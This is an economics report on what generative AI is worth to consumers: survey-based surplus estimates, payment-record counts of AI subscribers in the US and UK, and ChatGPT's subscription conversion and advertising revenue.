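Most users with high valuations use AI often. After allowing for other differences, the researchers estimate that regular users' median valuation is $36.90 a month higher than that of infrequent users. Using AI at work adds $9.10. Men value it at $9.40 more than women, and Asian participants at $19.40 more than white ones. College education made no measurable difference, and income made little.

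### Valuing AI at $20 without buying a $20 plan

About 51 million Americans, 44 percent of users, would turn down $20 to give up AI for a month. Collis's slides, *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, report a similar share in the late-2024 survey, where 42 percent of those offered $20 refused it. Yet *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) found in card records that only 2.9 percent of American consumers, or roughly one in twenty users, were paying for a major AI service in April 2026.

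One reason for the difference is that willingness to accept usually exceeds willingness to pay. The answers were also hypothetical, since nobody in the 2025 and 2026 surveys had to give up AI or received the money. In earlier work on Facebook, described on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, some of the same researchers told participants that they would carry out the choice of one person in every 200. They then monitored whether those who had agreed to leave Facebook stayed off it for 30 days. In another experiment, Dutch students named the sum they would want for a month without their smartphone cameras, and the researchers covered the lenses of those whose bids succeeded with signed tape that broke if peeled off. The blog assumes that the AI surveys worked in a similar way, but the 2026 paper lists hypothetical answers among its limitations.

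Collis reports that valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times as high when the choice was real as when it was hypothetical. If the same were true of chatbots, the survey would understate their value, and exaggerated answers to a hypothetical question could not explain why so few people subscribe.

In a study of AI's social effects, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) offered ChatGPT users $40 a week, about $173 a month, to stop using AI. They used software that blocked more than thirty AI assistants. All 625 participants had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so the offer was enough for some daily users. But the researchers admitted only people who were willing to take the money, so the study does not test the Stanford curve, on which about three-quarters of all users would accept that much.

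The most important reason, as in the ten-user example, is that the Stanford question is about losing every AI tool, while a seller charges only for what a paid plan adds to a free one. Participants in the same study used 2.6 different AI products on average, but after allowing for how often they used AI, those with more products did not value it more. Valuations also did not differ between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user. If so, the $11.48 or $124.50 is the value of having at least one chatbot, and no single company can charge for that while others offer one free.

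A paid subscription adds only $2.90 to the median valuation. Subscribers who pay for themselves should already have subtracted the fee from their answers, so the plan may be worth more to them than $2.90 a month.

### Are there too many heavy users in the sample?

In the March 2026 sample, 25.5 percent of participants had a paid subscription, about five times the share of users estimated from the card records. The survey counted subscriptions paid for by employers, while the card records leave out those plans and the smaller AI companies. These differences could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. People who earn money by answering surveys online are likely to spend more time with software than most Americans do, and more than half of the sample had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the national share.

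Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that their participants may be more digitally engaged than the public, but reply that they survey only people who use AI and take the number of users from an outside source. This corrects the number of users but not how much each of them uses AI. If the sample has too many regular users, the mean valuation is too high, and so is the total, even with the correct number of users.

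The error could be large because so much of the total comes from people with very high valuations. Suppose the share of users who value AI above $500 is twice as high on Prolific as among AI users generally. Halving that group on the recovered curve, and replacing those removed with typical users from the rest, lowers the mean from $124.50 to about $85 and the total from $172 billion to about $117 billion. The factor of two is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one.

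The researchers also argue that any bias is likely to be similar in each survey, so changes over time are more reliable than levels. This is a reasonable defence of the mean, but the figures for the median are less consistent. The paper gives the July 2025 median as $3.39 in its results table and as $2.27 in two places in the text. The claim that the median rose about fivefold by March 2026 depends on the lower figure. With the higher one, it slightly more than tripled. A footnote reports a median of only $0.52 from a December 2024 survey of 502 people. In the larger late-2024 survey on Collis's slides, half of the participants refused $3. Medians this small are hard to estimate precisely, because many people were close to indifferent and a few answers can move the result by several dollars.

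The $172 billion estimate may be too low. As the researchers point out, people might want more than twelve times the monthly sum to give up AI for a year, and they may overlook AI built into search engines and customer service. But 49 percent of participants used AI for their jobs, and they may refuse $200 to give it up partly because it helps them work. Forecasts of business productivity already include that benefit, so adding the $172 billion to them could count some of the value twice.

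### Comparing the surplus with revenue

Collis and Brynjolfsson compare the $97 billion in benefits to users for 2024 with about $7 billion in American revenue from generative AI at OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. On these figures, users received 93 percent of the combined gains. Collis compares this with the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept about 3 percent of the benefits of the major innovations of the late twentieth century.

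For 2025, the 2026 paper uses $14.2 billion, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe as the worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, excluding sales to businesses. Their source does not support this description. The number is a July 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner (2025) of that year's worldwide spending on generative AI models. Gartner's announcement discusses spending by organisations and does not mention the four companies or consumer subscriptions. As a forecast of a different kind of spending, the figure cannot serve as an upper limit on what American consumers paid.

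Gartner (2026) has since lowered its 2025 figure to $13.0 billion and expects $28.3 billion in 2026. The surplus is still about six times the 2026 forecast. If the surplus were only $117 billion, as in the example of a sample with too many heavy users, it would be about four times the forecast. The conclusion that users gain much more than they pay still holds after these corrections. The exact ratio means little, though, because it compares Americans' benefits with worldwide spending by a different group of customers.

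### Do households take the benefit as leisure?

In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied what people do with the time a chatbot saves, which a survey cannot show. Their data came from the measurement company Comscore, which recorded every website that more than 200,000 American households visited on their home computers between 2021 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to sort 160,000 websites into productive sites (such as education, shopping and job search), leisure sites (such as social media and games) and mixed sites.

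Simply comparing households that use ChatGPT with those that don't would be misleading. Someone who has just lost a job may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, without one causing the other. The researchers therefore calculated how much of each household's online time in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, went to sites that ChatGPT can largely replace, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet. This share helps predict who later adopted ChatGPT, but it should be unrelated to a job loss in 2024.

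Between 2022 and 2024, households with higher scores increased their leisure browsing more than similar households with lower scores, while their time on productive sites, including ChatGPT, did not change. A one-unit increase in the logarithm of the score was associated with a chance of having used ChatGPT that was 1.9 percentage points higher and with about 2.9 percent more leisure browsing. If ChatGPT explains the whole difference in browsing, its effect is 0.029 divided by 0.019, or about 1.5 on a logarithmic scale, which would mean that households that adopted it spent more than four times as long on leisure sites as they otherwise would have.

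The researchers also found that people were mostly on productive sites in the half hours around each ChatGPT visit. They conclude that the chatbot helps people finish chores faster and that households spend the time saved on leisure. Using a model of how people divide their time, they estimate that ChatGPT makes productive online tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient. Studies of particular jobs have found gains of roughly 25 to 56 percent. Blank and colleagues say the difference is partly because people are beginners at many household tasks and so have more to gain.

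The direction of this result is more believable than its size. ChatGPT took up only 0.4 percent of browsing time at the end of 2024, or about 2.5 percent among households that had ever tried it, so a fourfold rise in leisure would be surprising. Dividing by 0.019 also multiplies any error by about fifty. If people who visited many study sites in 2021 increased their leisure browsing for some other reason, such as leaving school, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would include that change, greatly enlarged. It is also unclear what the extra hours replaced. Productive time did not fall and total browsing rose, so the hours must have come from something outside the data, which cover neither phones nor life offline.

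If households take the benefit as leisure, sellers will find it hard to charge for it. A company can pay for the software out of the wages it saves, but a family that finishes planning its holiday early gains a free evening and no extra money. That gain would still count towards consumer surplus, and people may value it highly.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is a further reason to doubt that people can judge that value in advance. During the experiment, participants who went without AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for a single day, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also saw more people in person, and their working hours did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely and reported using AI less, though the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. Few people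 surveyed about giving up AI for a month have tried it, and they may not expect any benefit except the money.

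## How many households pay for AI and how much they spend

Bank and card records show that people pay far less for AI than they say they would want for giving it up. In the United States, these records show that 2 to 3 percent of households pay for AI, mostly about $20 a month. A British study found that 5 percent pay. The true American share is probably closer to the British figure, because American records likely miss many subscriptions bought through phones.

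### Users and payers

Bick, Blandin and Deming's figure of 56 percent for late 2025 covers Americans aged 18 to 64 and includes use at work. PYMNTS surveyed about 15,000 American consumers over five months about 54 personal tasks, such as editing emails and planning meals. *The Battle for AI Isn’t About Models. It’s About Habits* reports that 56 percent also used AI for at least one of these tasks by February 2026, up from 52 percent in October 2025.

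The Pew Research Center's figure is lower. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 49 percent of American adults in Pew's survey had ever used a chatbot. Pew included people over 64, who use AI less, and asked only about chatbots. At the high end, *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) cites a June 2025 estimate from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that 61 percent of adults had used AI in the previous six months.

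Casual users account for much of the gap between using AI and paying for it, but not all of it. In Pew's survey, 24 percent of adults used a chatbot every day, while Egan and colleagues found a subscription rate of 2.9 percent in card records. Even if every subscriber were a daily user, only one daily user in eight would be paying.

### Four counts from payment records

Egan and colleagues have the largest sample, covering 174 million American consumers and 114 billion card transactions from January 2021 to April 2026. They used transaction descriptions to find payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. In April 2026, 2.4 percent of consumers paid OpenAI and 0.5 percent paid Anthropic.

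Bowley and Wadford matched card payments and direct bank transfers by Bank of America customers to a list of AI merchants. PNC, another large American bank, follows a fixed group of its card customers in its *Consumer Health Check* (2026). The share of PNC households paying for generative AI rose from 0.1 percent in 2023 to 2.0 percent in early 2026, more than doubling each year.

*Who Pays for AI?*, a British study by the economists Nikhil Datta, Peter John Lambert and Patrick Schneider, used anonymised bank and card transactions. It found that about one adult in 20 pays for an AI product, according to the University of Warwick's summary, *UK consumer spending on AI now over £1 billion per year* (2026).

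| Source | Who is in the data | App-store purchases | Share paying | Approximate share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNC | PNC's card customers | Probably missed | 2.0% of households | 1% |
| Bowley and Wadford | Bank of America's customers | Probably missed | 3% of households | 1.5% |
| Egan and colleagues | 174 million US consumers | Missed unless corrected for | 2.9% of consumers | 2.9% |
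| University of Warwick | UK bank and card users | Estimated and included | 5% of adults | 5% |

The last column assumes two adults in each household and one subscriber in each paying household. The two American figures of about 3 percent differ because one is a share of adults and the other is a share of households. If 2.9 percent of adults pay, then under these assumptions almost 6 percent of households have a subscriber, twice the share Bowley and Wadford found.

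A single bank sees only part of what its customers spend. Someone with a checking account at PNC may pay for ChatGPT with another company's credit card, and PNC would count that household as not paying. Bank of America leaves out cardholders with fewer than five transactions a month, which removes rarely used cards but still includes people who mainly use another company's card.

The two banks also disagree about growth. Bowley and Wadford report that the number of paying households in February 2026 was 38 percent above the average for 2024. Working back from 3 percent, the 2024 average was about 2.2 percent of households, when PNC's share was still around half a percent. The most likely reason is that Bank of America counts AI features "embedded within broader applications" as well as standalone chatbots, so its list probably includes services that had paying customers before chatbots took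 off. If so, PNC's data are the better guide to both the number of chatbot subscribers and its growth.

Michigan Public gives a third growth rate, saying that 10 percent more households paid for AI in February than a year earlier. But the 10.4 percent in Bowley and Wadford's text seems more likely to be the rise in the median payment.

### Subscriptions bought through an app store

Someone who subscribes inside ChatGPT's iPhone app pays Apple, which keeps a commission and passes the rest to OpenAI. The personal finance site MoneyMagpie warns that such subscriptions may not appear on a bank statement under the AI company's name. A researcher who searches card records for "OpenAI" could therefore miss them.

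According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT dominates mobile AI market*, the ChatGPT app took in $1.35 billion from January to July 2025, and Americans account for 38 percent of its revenue. That is about $73 million a month from the United States, which would equal 3.7 million subscriptions at $20 each, or one each for 1.4 percent of American adults.

Spending in generative AI apps has since doubled. Sensor Tower's *Tech Giants Drive Rapid Growth for Generative AI Apps in 2025* (Briskman, 2025) estimates that users worldwide spent nearly $1.9 billion in these apps in the first half of 2025. *ChatGPT Loses Majority Share as Gemini and Claude Close In* (Particle News) reports that spending was on track to pass $4 billion in the first half of 2026. If ChatGPT's American subscribers grew at the same rate, those who pay through an app store would now make up nearly 3 percent of adults, about the same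 share as Egan and colleagues found paying any of the four companies.

Some people pay for one service directly and another through an app store, so the two shares overlap. ChatGPT has also lost market share to rivals, so its app sales probably grew more slowly than the total. Allowing for both, a reasonable estimate is that 4 to 5 percent of American adults pay for AI, in line with the British result. OpenAI's worldwide count of about 50 million subscribers is also consistent with this estimate. If a quarter of them were American, they alone would be 4.7 percent of American adults, about twice the 2.4 percent in the card records.

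With 56 percent of adults using AI and 4.5 percent paying for it, about one user in twelve has a paid plan, compared with one in twenty based on card records alone. This estimate depends on several rough assumptions, especially the price of $20. If some subscribers are on ChatGPT's $8 plan, the same revenue would come from more people.

### Who pays

All four sources find that younger and richer people are more likely to pay, but they differ considerably on how much more likely. In Egan and colleagues' records, people under 55 are 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people. In the British study, people under 30 are five times as likely to pay as people over 60. Much of the difference comes from the choice of age groups, because the under-55 group combines 25-year-olds with 50-year-olds, while the British comparison leaves out everyone between 30 and 60.

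The February edition of PNC's report suggests that the share of households paying for AI drops late in life. In January 2026, 2.5 percent of Gen Z households paid, compared with 2.3 percent of millennials, 2.4 percent of Gen X and 0.5 percent of baby boomers. Each group's share had more than doubled in a year.

PNC finds the widest gap by income. Its top third of households by income were five times as likely to pay as its bottom third, 3.0 percent against 0.6 percent. In Egan and colleagues' records, the share paying among people with incomes above $200,000 is only 1.7 times the share among people with incomes below $50,000. The British ratio between the top and bottom fifths is just under two. PNC's method may exaggerate the gap. The bank estimates income from the money that arrives in a household's accounts, so a well-paid family whose salaries go to another bank appears to have a low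 income. That family probably also pays for AI from the other bank, which would lower the measured share of paying households in PNC's lower-income group.

In Britain, occupation matters more than income in whether people pay for AI. Datta, Lambert and Schneider found that 16 percent of people in office-based roles, such as academics and IT workers, pay for AI personally, compared with 2.5 percent of nurses and midwives. Datta concludes that people buy AI tools partly for what the tools can do at work.

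The accounting firm Deloitte estimates that British workers spend £1 billion a year of their own money on AI tools for their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *Deloitte Estimates UK Workers Spend £1 Billion a Year* (2026). That is about as much as the bank records show for all personal AI subscriptions. Both figures can't be exactly right unless hardly anyone pays for AI to use at home, and Deloitte's is more likely to be too high because it comes from a survey. But even if the true figure were half that, a large part of what statisticians would call household spending on AI would be for work. These subscribers may cancel when their employer buys them a licence, and the seller would then have a business customer in place of a consumer.

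### Why surveys find so many more subscribers

Surveys show a much larger share of users paying than payment records do. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 34 percent of Claude's users said they had a paid plan, as did 32 percent of ChatGPT's and 18 percent of Gemini's. Employers pay for some of these plans, but 79 percent of ChatGPT's paying users said they used their own money. So 25 percent of ChatGPT users reported paying for themselves, three times the share estimated from card records and app-store purchases combined.

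Only 28 percent of Microsoft Copilot's paid plans are personal, and employers or schools provide the rest. Even perfect household payment data would miss most Copilot subscribers, because they don't pay for their plans themselves.

Bundles also make it harder to count who pays for AI. Google sells Gemini's stronger models together with online storage, and Microsoft includes Copilot in its household Office subscriptions. A person who pays for Office and uses Copilot may reasonably say they pay for AI, though they might have bought the same package without it. Egan and colleagues' four providers do not include Microsoft. Families complicate the count too, because some young people use a subscription that their parents pay for, as Bowley and Wadford point out.

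None of this seems enough to explain a threefold gap. The rest of the gap probably arises because online surveys include too many heavy users, which may also inflate the $172 billion estimate.

Surveys of the whole population give a lower figure. ContentGrip's *The rise of AI subscriptions* reports that one American in ten pays for premium AI tools and 75 percent pay for video streaming. In CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, PNC economist Brian LeBlanc puts streaming at roughly 25 percent of consumers and AI at 2 percent of households. The survey's streaming figure is three times PNC's, which suggests that bank records undercount subscriptions of every kind. Comparing AI with streaming within one source avoids most of that problem. Streaming is about twelve times as common as AI in PNC's data and seven or eight times as common in the survey.

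Self-reported spending is even harder to reconcile with the records. In The Desk's *Bango survey* (2025), Americans reported paying an average of $66 a month for roughly four AI subscriptions, and 14 percent reported paying for eight or more. The respondents were enthusiasts who already paid for AI. Bango sells technology for bundling subscriptions, so it stands to benefit from the survey's conclusion that most people want AI bundled with services like Netflix. Egan and colleagues found that nearly all paying users were on plans of $30 a month or less.

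### What a subscriber spends

The British study gives total spending and the share of adults who pay, which is enough to calculate the average spent per paying adult. The United Kingdom has about 55 million adults, so the one in 20 who pay number about 2.75 million.

**£1 billion ÷ 2.75 million subscribers ÷ 12 months = £30 a month**

The true average is probably a little higher, because spending is "over" £1 billion. That figure seems to be the current yearly rate, since the university describes spending as "now" over £1 billion a year. If it is instead the total for the past year, the average is £42 a month, because subscriber numbers roughly double each year and so averaged only about 72 percent of today's number over those twelve months.

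A $20 plan costs a little under £20 in Britain with value-added tax, so the £30 average is about one and a half times the price of an ordinary subscription. Some people pay for two services. Others have moved to more expensive plans, and the university attributes part of Claude's recent growth in Britain to these plans, particularly among people in technical and professional jobs. If every subscriber had just one plan, at either £20 or £100, one in eight would need to be on the £100 plan for the average to reach £30.

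Of the £30, £5 is value-added tax. If the customer subscribed through a phone app and the app store kept 30 percent of the remaining £25, the AI company would receive £17.50.

The median American household that pays for AI spends $20 a month, according to Bowley and Wadford. About 60 percent of paying households spend $20 or less, while 7 percent spend more than $100. If the first group spends $20 on average, the heaviest spenders $150 and everyone in between $40, the overall average is about $36, and the top 7 percent account for almost 30 percent of the total.

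The $100 households seem to contradict Egan and colleagues' finding that nearly everyone is on a basic plan. This may be because Bank of America adds up everything a household spends on AI, so a couple with two $20 subscriptions each would count as spending $80. Its payments data can also include small-business clients, who have more reason to buy an expensive plan. The share of households paying $21 to $40 has risen by half since 2024. That may reflect second subscriptions or just sales tax, since a $20 plan with 8 percent tax costs $21.60.

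### AI in the household budget

Britain has about 28.6 million households, so £1 billion a year spent on AI averages £35 per household. The Office for National Statistics put average household spending at about £620 a week in the year to March 2024, or some £32,000 a year, so AI accounts for about £1 in every £900 that households spend.

If 2.9 percent of U.S. adults paid $25 a month for AI, they would spend $2.3 billion a year, or $17 per household. If 5 percent paid $36 a month, the total would be $5.8 billion a year, or $43 per household. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the average household's spending at about $78,500 in 2024, so even the higher figure is about $1 in every $1,800 spent. The average household spends more than $1,000 a year on mobile phone service.

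These totals also allow a better comparison with the estimate of what AI is worth to Americans, since both cover the same country and leave out business purchases. The estimated consumer surplus of $172 billion is 30 to 75 times what American households pay, and the lower estimate of $117 billion is 20 to 50 times as much.

Film and television subscriptions are the nearest comparison in a household's budget. British consumers spend an average of £175 a year on them, according to Barclays' *Will 2025 be the year consumers act on streamflation* (2025). An AI subscriber paying £30 a month spends about £360 a year, roughly twice as much. Averaged over all adults, however, AI spending is £18 a year, about a tenth of the streaming figure.

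Bank of America Institute's *Consumers subscribe to more spending* (2026) groups AI with newspapers, magazines and audiobooks. In the United States, this category makes up 7 percent of subscription spending excluding utilities, compared with 43 percent for entertainment and retail memberships, so AI brings in at most a sixth as much. The category is growing faster than any other, by 61 percent in a year among Gen Z customers and 51 percent among younger millennials, but Gen Z spends the least on subscriptions overall. For AI to reach the size of entertainment, Gen X and older millennials, who spend about 40 percent more than Gen Z, would have to take it up as eagerly as younger customers.

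Bank of America analysts expect the American market could reach $75 billion a year. At $20 a month, that would take 312 million subscriptions, more than the country's roughly 267 million adults. The total averages $560 a year per household, or 0.7 percent of average household spending. A household could afford this, since it is about half of a typical mobile bill, but the money would have to come mainly from plans that cost much more than $20 a month, or from something other than subscriptions.

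### Is AI where streaming once was?

Sekoul Krastev, a behavioural researcher who co-founded the Decision Lab, told Michigan Public that he expects AI subscriptions to "go up sharply" once paying for them becomes normal. He said streaming also grew slowly at first.

The British data are the strongest evidence for this view. Subscriber numbers there are doubling every year, and the growth rate is still rising. More British adults are now signing up for AI than for Netflix, Spotify or Disney+. However, most people who want those services already have them, and someone who cancels and returns may be counted as a new sign-up.

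New British subscribers are also more typical of the population than early ones were. Men outnumbered women three to one among the first subscribers, but only 1.2 to one among new ones in 2026. Early subscribers earned 70 percent more than the average worker, and recent ones earn 30 percent more. This suggests that demand extends beyond programmers and well-paid enthusiasts. In Bank of America's data, median spending grew fastest in households earning $75,000 to $125,000.

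If the share of British adults who pay for AI keeps doubling each year from 5 percent in 2026, it would reach 40 percent in 2029. According to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, half of Britons use AI every week, so 40 percent would equal four in five of today's weekly users. Growth will slow before then unless many more people start using AI.

In PNC's data, the share of households paying for AI has recently grown 150 percent a year. At that pace, it would rise from 2 percent to streaming's 25 percent in less than three years. Bank of America's figures imply growth of about 22 percent a year since 2024, and at that rate a service with 3 percent of households would need almost eleven years to reach 25 percent. PNC probably has the better measure of chatbots, but few products keep growing at 150 percent a year for long.

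Streaming also had advantages that chatbots lack. Netflix introduced it in 2007 at no extra charge to customers who already paid for DVDs by post, and had no permanent free plan. People who wanted to watch its shows had to subscribe or borrow a password. Anyone can use a chatbot for free, so Krastev's prediction requires either that free plans get worse or that paid plans become much better than free ones.

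Each streaming service also had programmes that no other service could offer, which is why many households came to pay for several. Egan and colleagues find that consumers increasingly treat the main AI services as substitutes. The comparison with streaming would hold only if AI companies made products that differ as much as streaming catalogues do.

Most households would have to add AI as a new expense to a budget already full of subscriptions. Streaming replaced cable packages and DVD rentals, and a family that cancelled cable often had money left over after paying for Netflix. Few families have an existing bill that a chatbot could replace, apart from those who pay a tutor or translator or buy AI for freelance work. Greg Portell of the consulting firm Kearney told Michigan Public that companies may avoid the need for a separate bill by adding AI to something people already pay for, such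 as Amazon Prime or internet service. That could put paid AI into far more homes than $20 plans have, but the AI company would share the fee with the firm that sells the bundle.

Some people have no use for AI at any price. In a CivicScience poll that Bowley and Wadford cite, 37 percent of respondents chose none of the listed everyday uses of AI as practical or helpful. The poll ended in January 2026, and better models may change some minds. If they don't, the market for AI subscriptions will stay smaller than the market for streaming, which almost anyone with a television can enjoy.

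## Why most users stay on free plans, and what advertising can earn from them

Like Carla in the ten-user example, people choosing a chatbot plan compare the paid version with the free one, and they upgrade only if:

**value of paid plan − value of free plan ≥ price**

A user who values ChatGPT's free plan at $60 a month and its $20 plan at $72 would stay on the free plan and keep the $60 surplus, because upgrading would add only $12 of value for $20. A user who values the free plan at $5 and the paid plan at $30 would subscribe, despite valuing each plan less than half as much as the first user does.

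The $60 user would pay if the price fell to $12, the paid plan improved until it was worth $80, or the free plan got worse until it was worth $52. A better model wouldn't persuade them to pay if OpenAI gave it to everyone and both plans became worth $15 more, because the difference between the plans would still be $12.

Much of what a paid plan adds is also useless to light users. Someone who asks a chatbot three questions a week never reaches the free plan's message limit, so they gain nothing from a higher one.

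### How much to give away

A more generous free plan can attract users and still reduce revenue. For example, a chatbot with 100 million users, 8 percent of them on a $20 monthly plan, earns $160 million a month from subscriptions. If the seller improves the free plan and 20 million more people join, but the conversion rate falls to 6 percent, subscribers drop from 8 million to 7.2 million and revenue drops to $144 million. The seller also has to pay for the computing of about 21 million more free users. To keep subscription revenue at $160 million, about 6.7 percent of users would have to subscribe.

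OpenAI has responded by selling ChatGPT at more prices. According to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads Consumer AI Use as OpenAI Pushes New Paid Tiers*, the Go plan launched in January 2026 at $8 a month, compared with $20 for Plus, and allows more messages, uploads and image creation than the free plan. Heavy users could already buy the Pro plan for $200. In September OpenAI added a $500 plan, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*.

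Go is meant for people like the $60 user. If it gives them $9 of the $12 in value that Plus would add, they'll pay $8 for it. But Plus subscribers may move down too. Each one who does pays $12 a month less, so OpenAI needs three new Go subscribers to make up for every two who switch. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) adds a psychological reason to offer something in between, finding that people favour a service with advertising as a compromise between a free one and a full subscription. However, it measures what people intend to do, and many who intend to pay never will.

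Newer features give subscribers something the free plan lacks. On 29 September OpenAI introduced Dots, AI agents that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, for paying users only. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". On 2 December the company extended Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI said greater efficiency had made this possible, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists Dots in the Plus, Pro and business plans, but not in Go or the free plan.

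If OpenAI keeps moving features to cheaper plans as their running costs fall, today's reasons to subscribe are temporary, and it will need to keep adding new ones. An agent that works for hours may suit this approach better than a chatbot, because it costs more to run and rivals will find it harder to give away.

### ChatGPT's conversion rate

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, so about 8.3 percent of users paid. This is close to the estimate for American AI users, but that estimate leaves out plans that employers pay for.

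OpenAI's total of paying ChatGPT subscribers covers both individual and business subscriptions, but OpenAI has not disclosed the split or whether education accounts count, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The total presumably includes Go subscribers, since they pay, but it is unclear whether it includes people on free trials.

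Faisal also points out that the 50 million subscribers OpenAI reported in February were consumers only, so the number has not simply doubled. The Russian trade publication Sostav.ru reports in *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026) that there were also more than 9 million paid business accounts in February, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Date | Paying subscribers | Users | Conversion rate | Business plans included? |
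|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 40 million | 800 million | 5% | Yes |
| February 2026, consumers only | 50 million | 900 million | 5.6% | No |
| February 2026, with business accounts | 59 million | 900 million | 6.6% | Yes |
| December 2026 | 100 million | 1.2 billion | 8.3% | Yes |
| OpenAI's target for 2030 | 220 million | 2.6 billion | 8.5% | Probably |

The subscriber count for November 2025 is 5 percent of the user count PYMNTS reports. PYMNTS calls those users monthly, but they were probably weekly, since OpenAI counted 900 million weekly users only three months later.

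The share of ChatGPT users who pay, including those on business plans, rose by about two-thirds in a year. The rate for consumers alone is less certain, but it has probably risen too. If it had stayed at 5.6 percent, ChatGPT would have had 67 million consumer subscribers in December, and the other 33 million subscribers would have been business users, almost four times as many as in February. Growth that fast seems unlikely. If business users still make up about 15 percent of subscribers, the consumer rate is now about 7 percent.

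Part of any increase in the conversion rate may come from the $8 Go plan, which makes it cheaper to subscribe without making ChatGPT more valuable. At the same conversion rate, a hundred million subscribers would bring in $24 billion a year on Plus but $9.6 billion on Go, before app store commissions.

OpenAI has almost reached its 2030 conversion rate four years early, but it has only 100 million of the 220 million subscribers it wants by the end of 2030. Reaching that target would take growth of about 22 percent a year. If the conversion rate stays where it is, almost all of that growth must come from new users. ChatGPT would need about 29 million more users a month, and it gained about 33 million a month between February and December. Most of those users seem to have joined before the autumn, because *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a report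 by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, says OpenAI had already announced 1.2 billion weekly users on 29 September. The figures are rounded, though, so tens of millions could have joined later.

Those new users may be less willing to pay than current ones, since early subscribers tend to be richer, as they were in Britain. At 220 million subscribers, annual revenue would be $53 billion if all of them were on Plus and $21 billion if all were on Go.

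### Charging advertisers instead

Even if OpenAI meets its target, more than nine users in ten will pay nothing. Advertising lets a seller earn money from them without persuading them to subscribe. Jon, the least enthusiastic of the ten users in the earlier example, values either plan at $2 a month and will never subscribe. But when he asks for a cheap hotel in Lisbon, a hotel chain may pay more than $2 for one click on its ad. The seller's income from Jon depends on what he might buy from the advertiser, and hardly at all on how much he values the chatbot.

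OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. PYMNTS reports that it intended to start with the free and Go plans in the United States, placing labelled ads below the answers and matching them to the conversation. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) adds that free users could avoid the ads by upgrading to Plus or Pro, or by accepting fewer free messages a day.

OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 31 August, puts annualized ad revenue at $1 billion after less than 200 days, with tens of thousands of advertisers. Companies could buy the ads in one country in April and in 63 by 24 September, according to Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026).

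The latest figures come from OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, who said in early December that annualized ad revenue was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). Retailers spend unusually heavily around Cyber Monday, and annualizing revenue from a peak period overstates the yearly total, so the $2 billion figure is the safer guide to an ordinary month. A whole December at the higher rate would bring in only about $80 million more than one at the lower rate.

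Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. At August's pace it would earn $250 million a quarter, compared with the $10 billion OpenAI took in from July to September (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

### Advertising revenue per user

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has one of the world's largest advertising businesses. The table shows each company's yearly advertising revenue per user. The figures for Facebook and Meta come from their annual results.

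| Service | Yearly advertising revenue | Users | Revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, August 2026 | $1 billion (annualized) | 1 billion a week | $1.00 |
| ChatGPT, before the holidays | $2 billion (annualized) | 1.2 billion a week | $1.67 |
| ChatGPT, after Cyber Monday | $3 billion (annualized) | 1.2 billion a week | $2.50 |
| Facebook, 2012 | $4.3 billion | 1.06 billion a month | $4 |
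| Meta, 2024 | $160 billion | 3.35 billion a day | $48 |

ChatGPT's figures are a little low because they include Plus and Pro subscribers, who see no ads, and people in countries where the ads have not yet started. Meta's figure is comparatively high because it counts only people who use one of its apps on a given day. Neither problem comes close to explaining the twenty- to thirtyfold gap.

Facebook in 2012 is a more encouraging comparison for OpenAI. It had about as many users as ChatGPT has now and had sold ads for years, but earned only about $4 per user. ChatGPT has reached more than 40 percent of that amount in under ten months, even using the $2 billion figure. If ChatGPT earned Meta's $48 from each of its 1.1 billion non-paying users, advertising would bring in $53 billion a year, as much as 220 million Plus subscriptions.

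ChatGPT may never earn as much from advertising as Facebook and Instagram do. People scroll through those apps for long stretches and see many ads, while someone with a question for ChatGPT often leaves after reading the answer. But ChatGPT users often say exactly what they want. OpenAI gives the examples of people choosing business software or planning a renovation, and companies pay well to reach people who are about to spend money.

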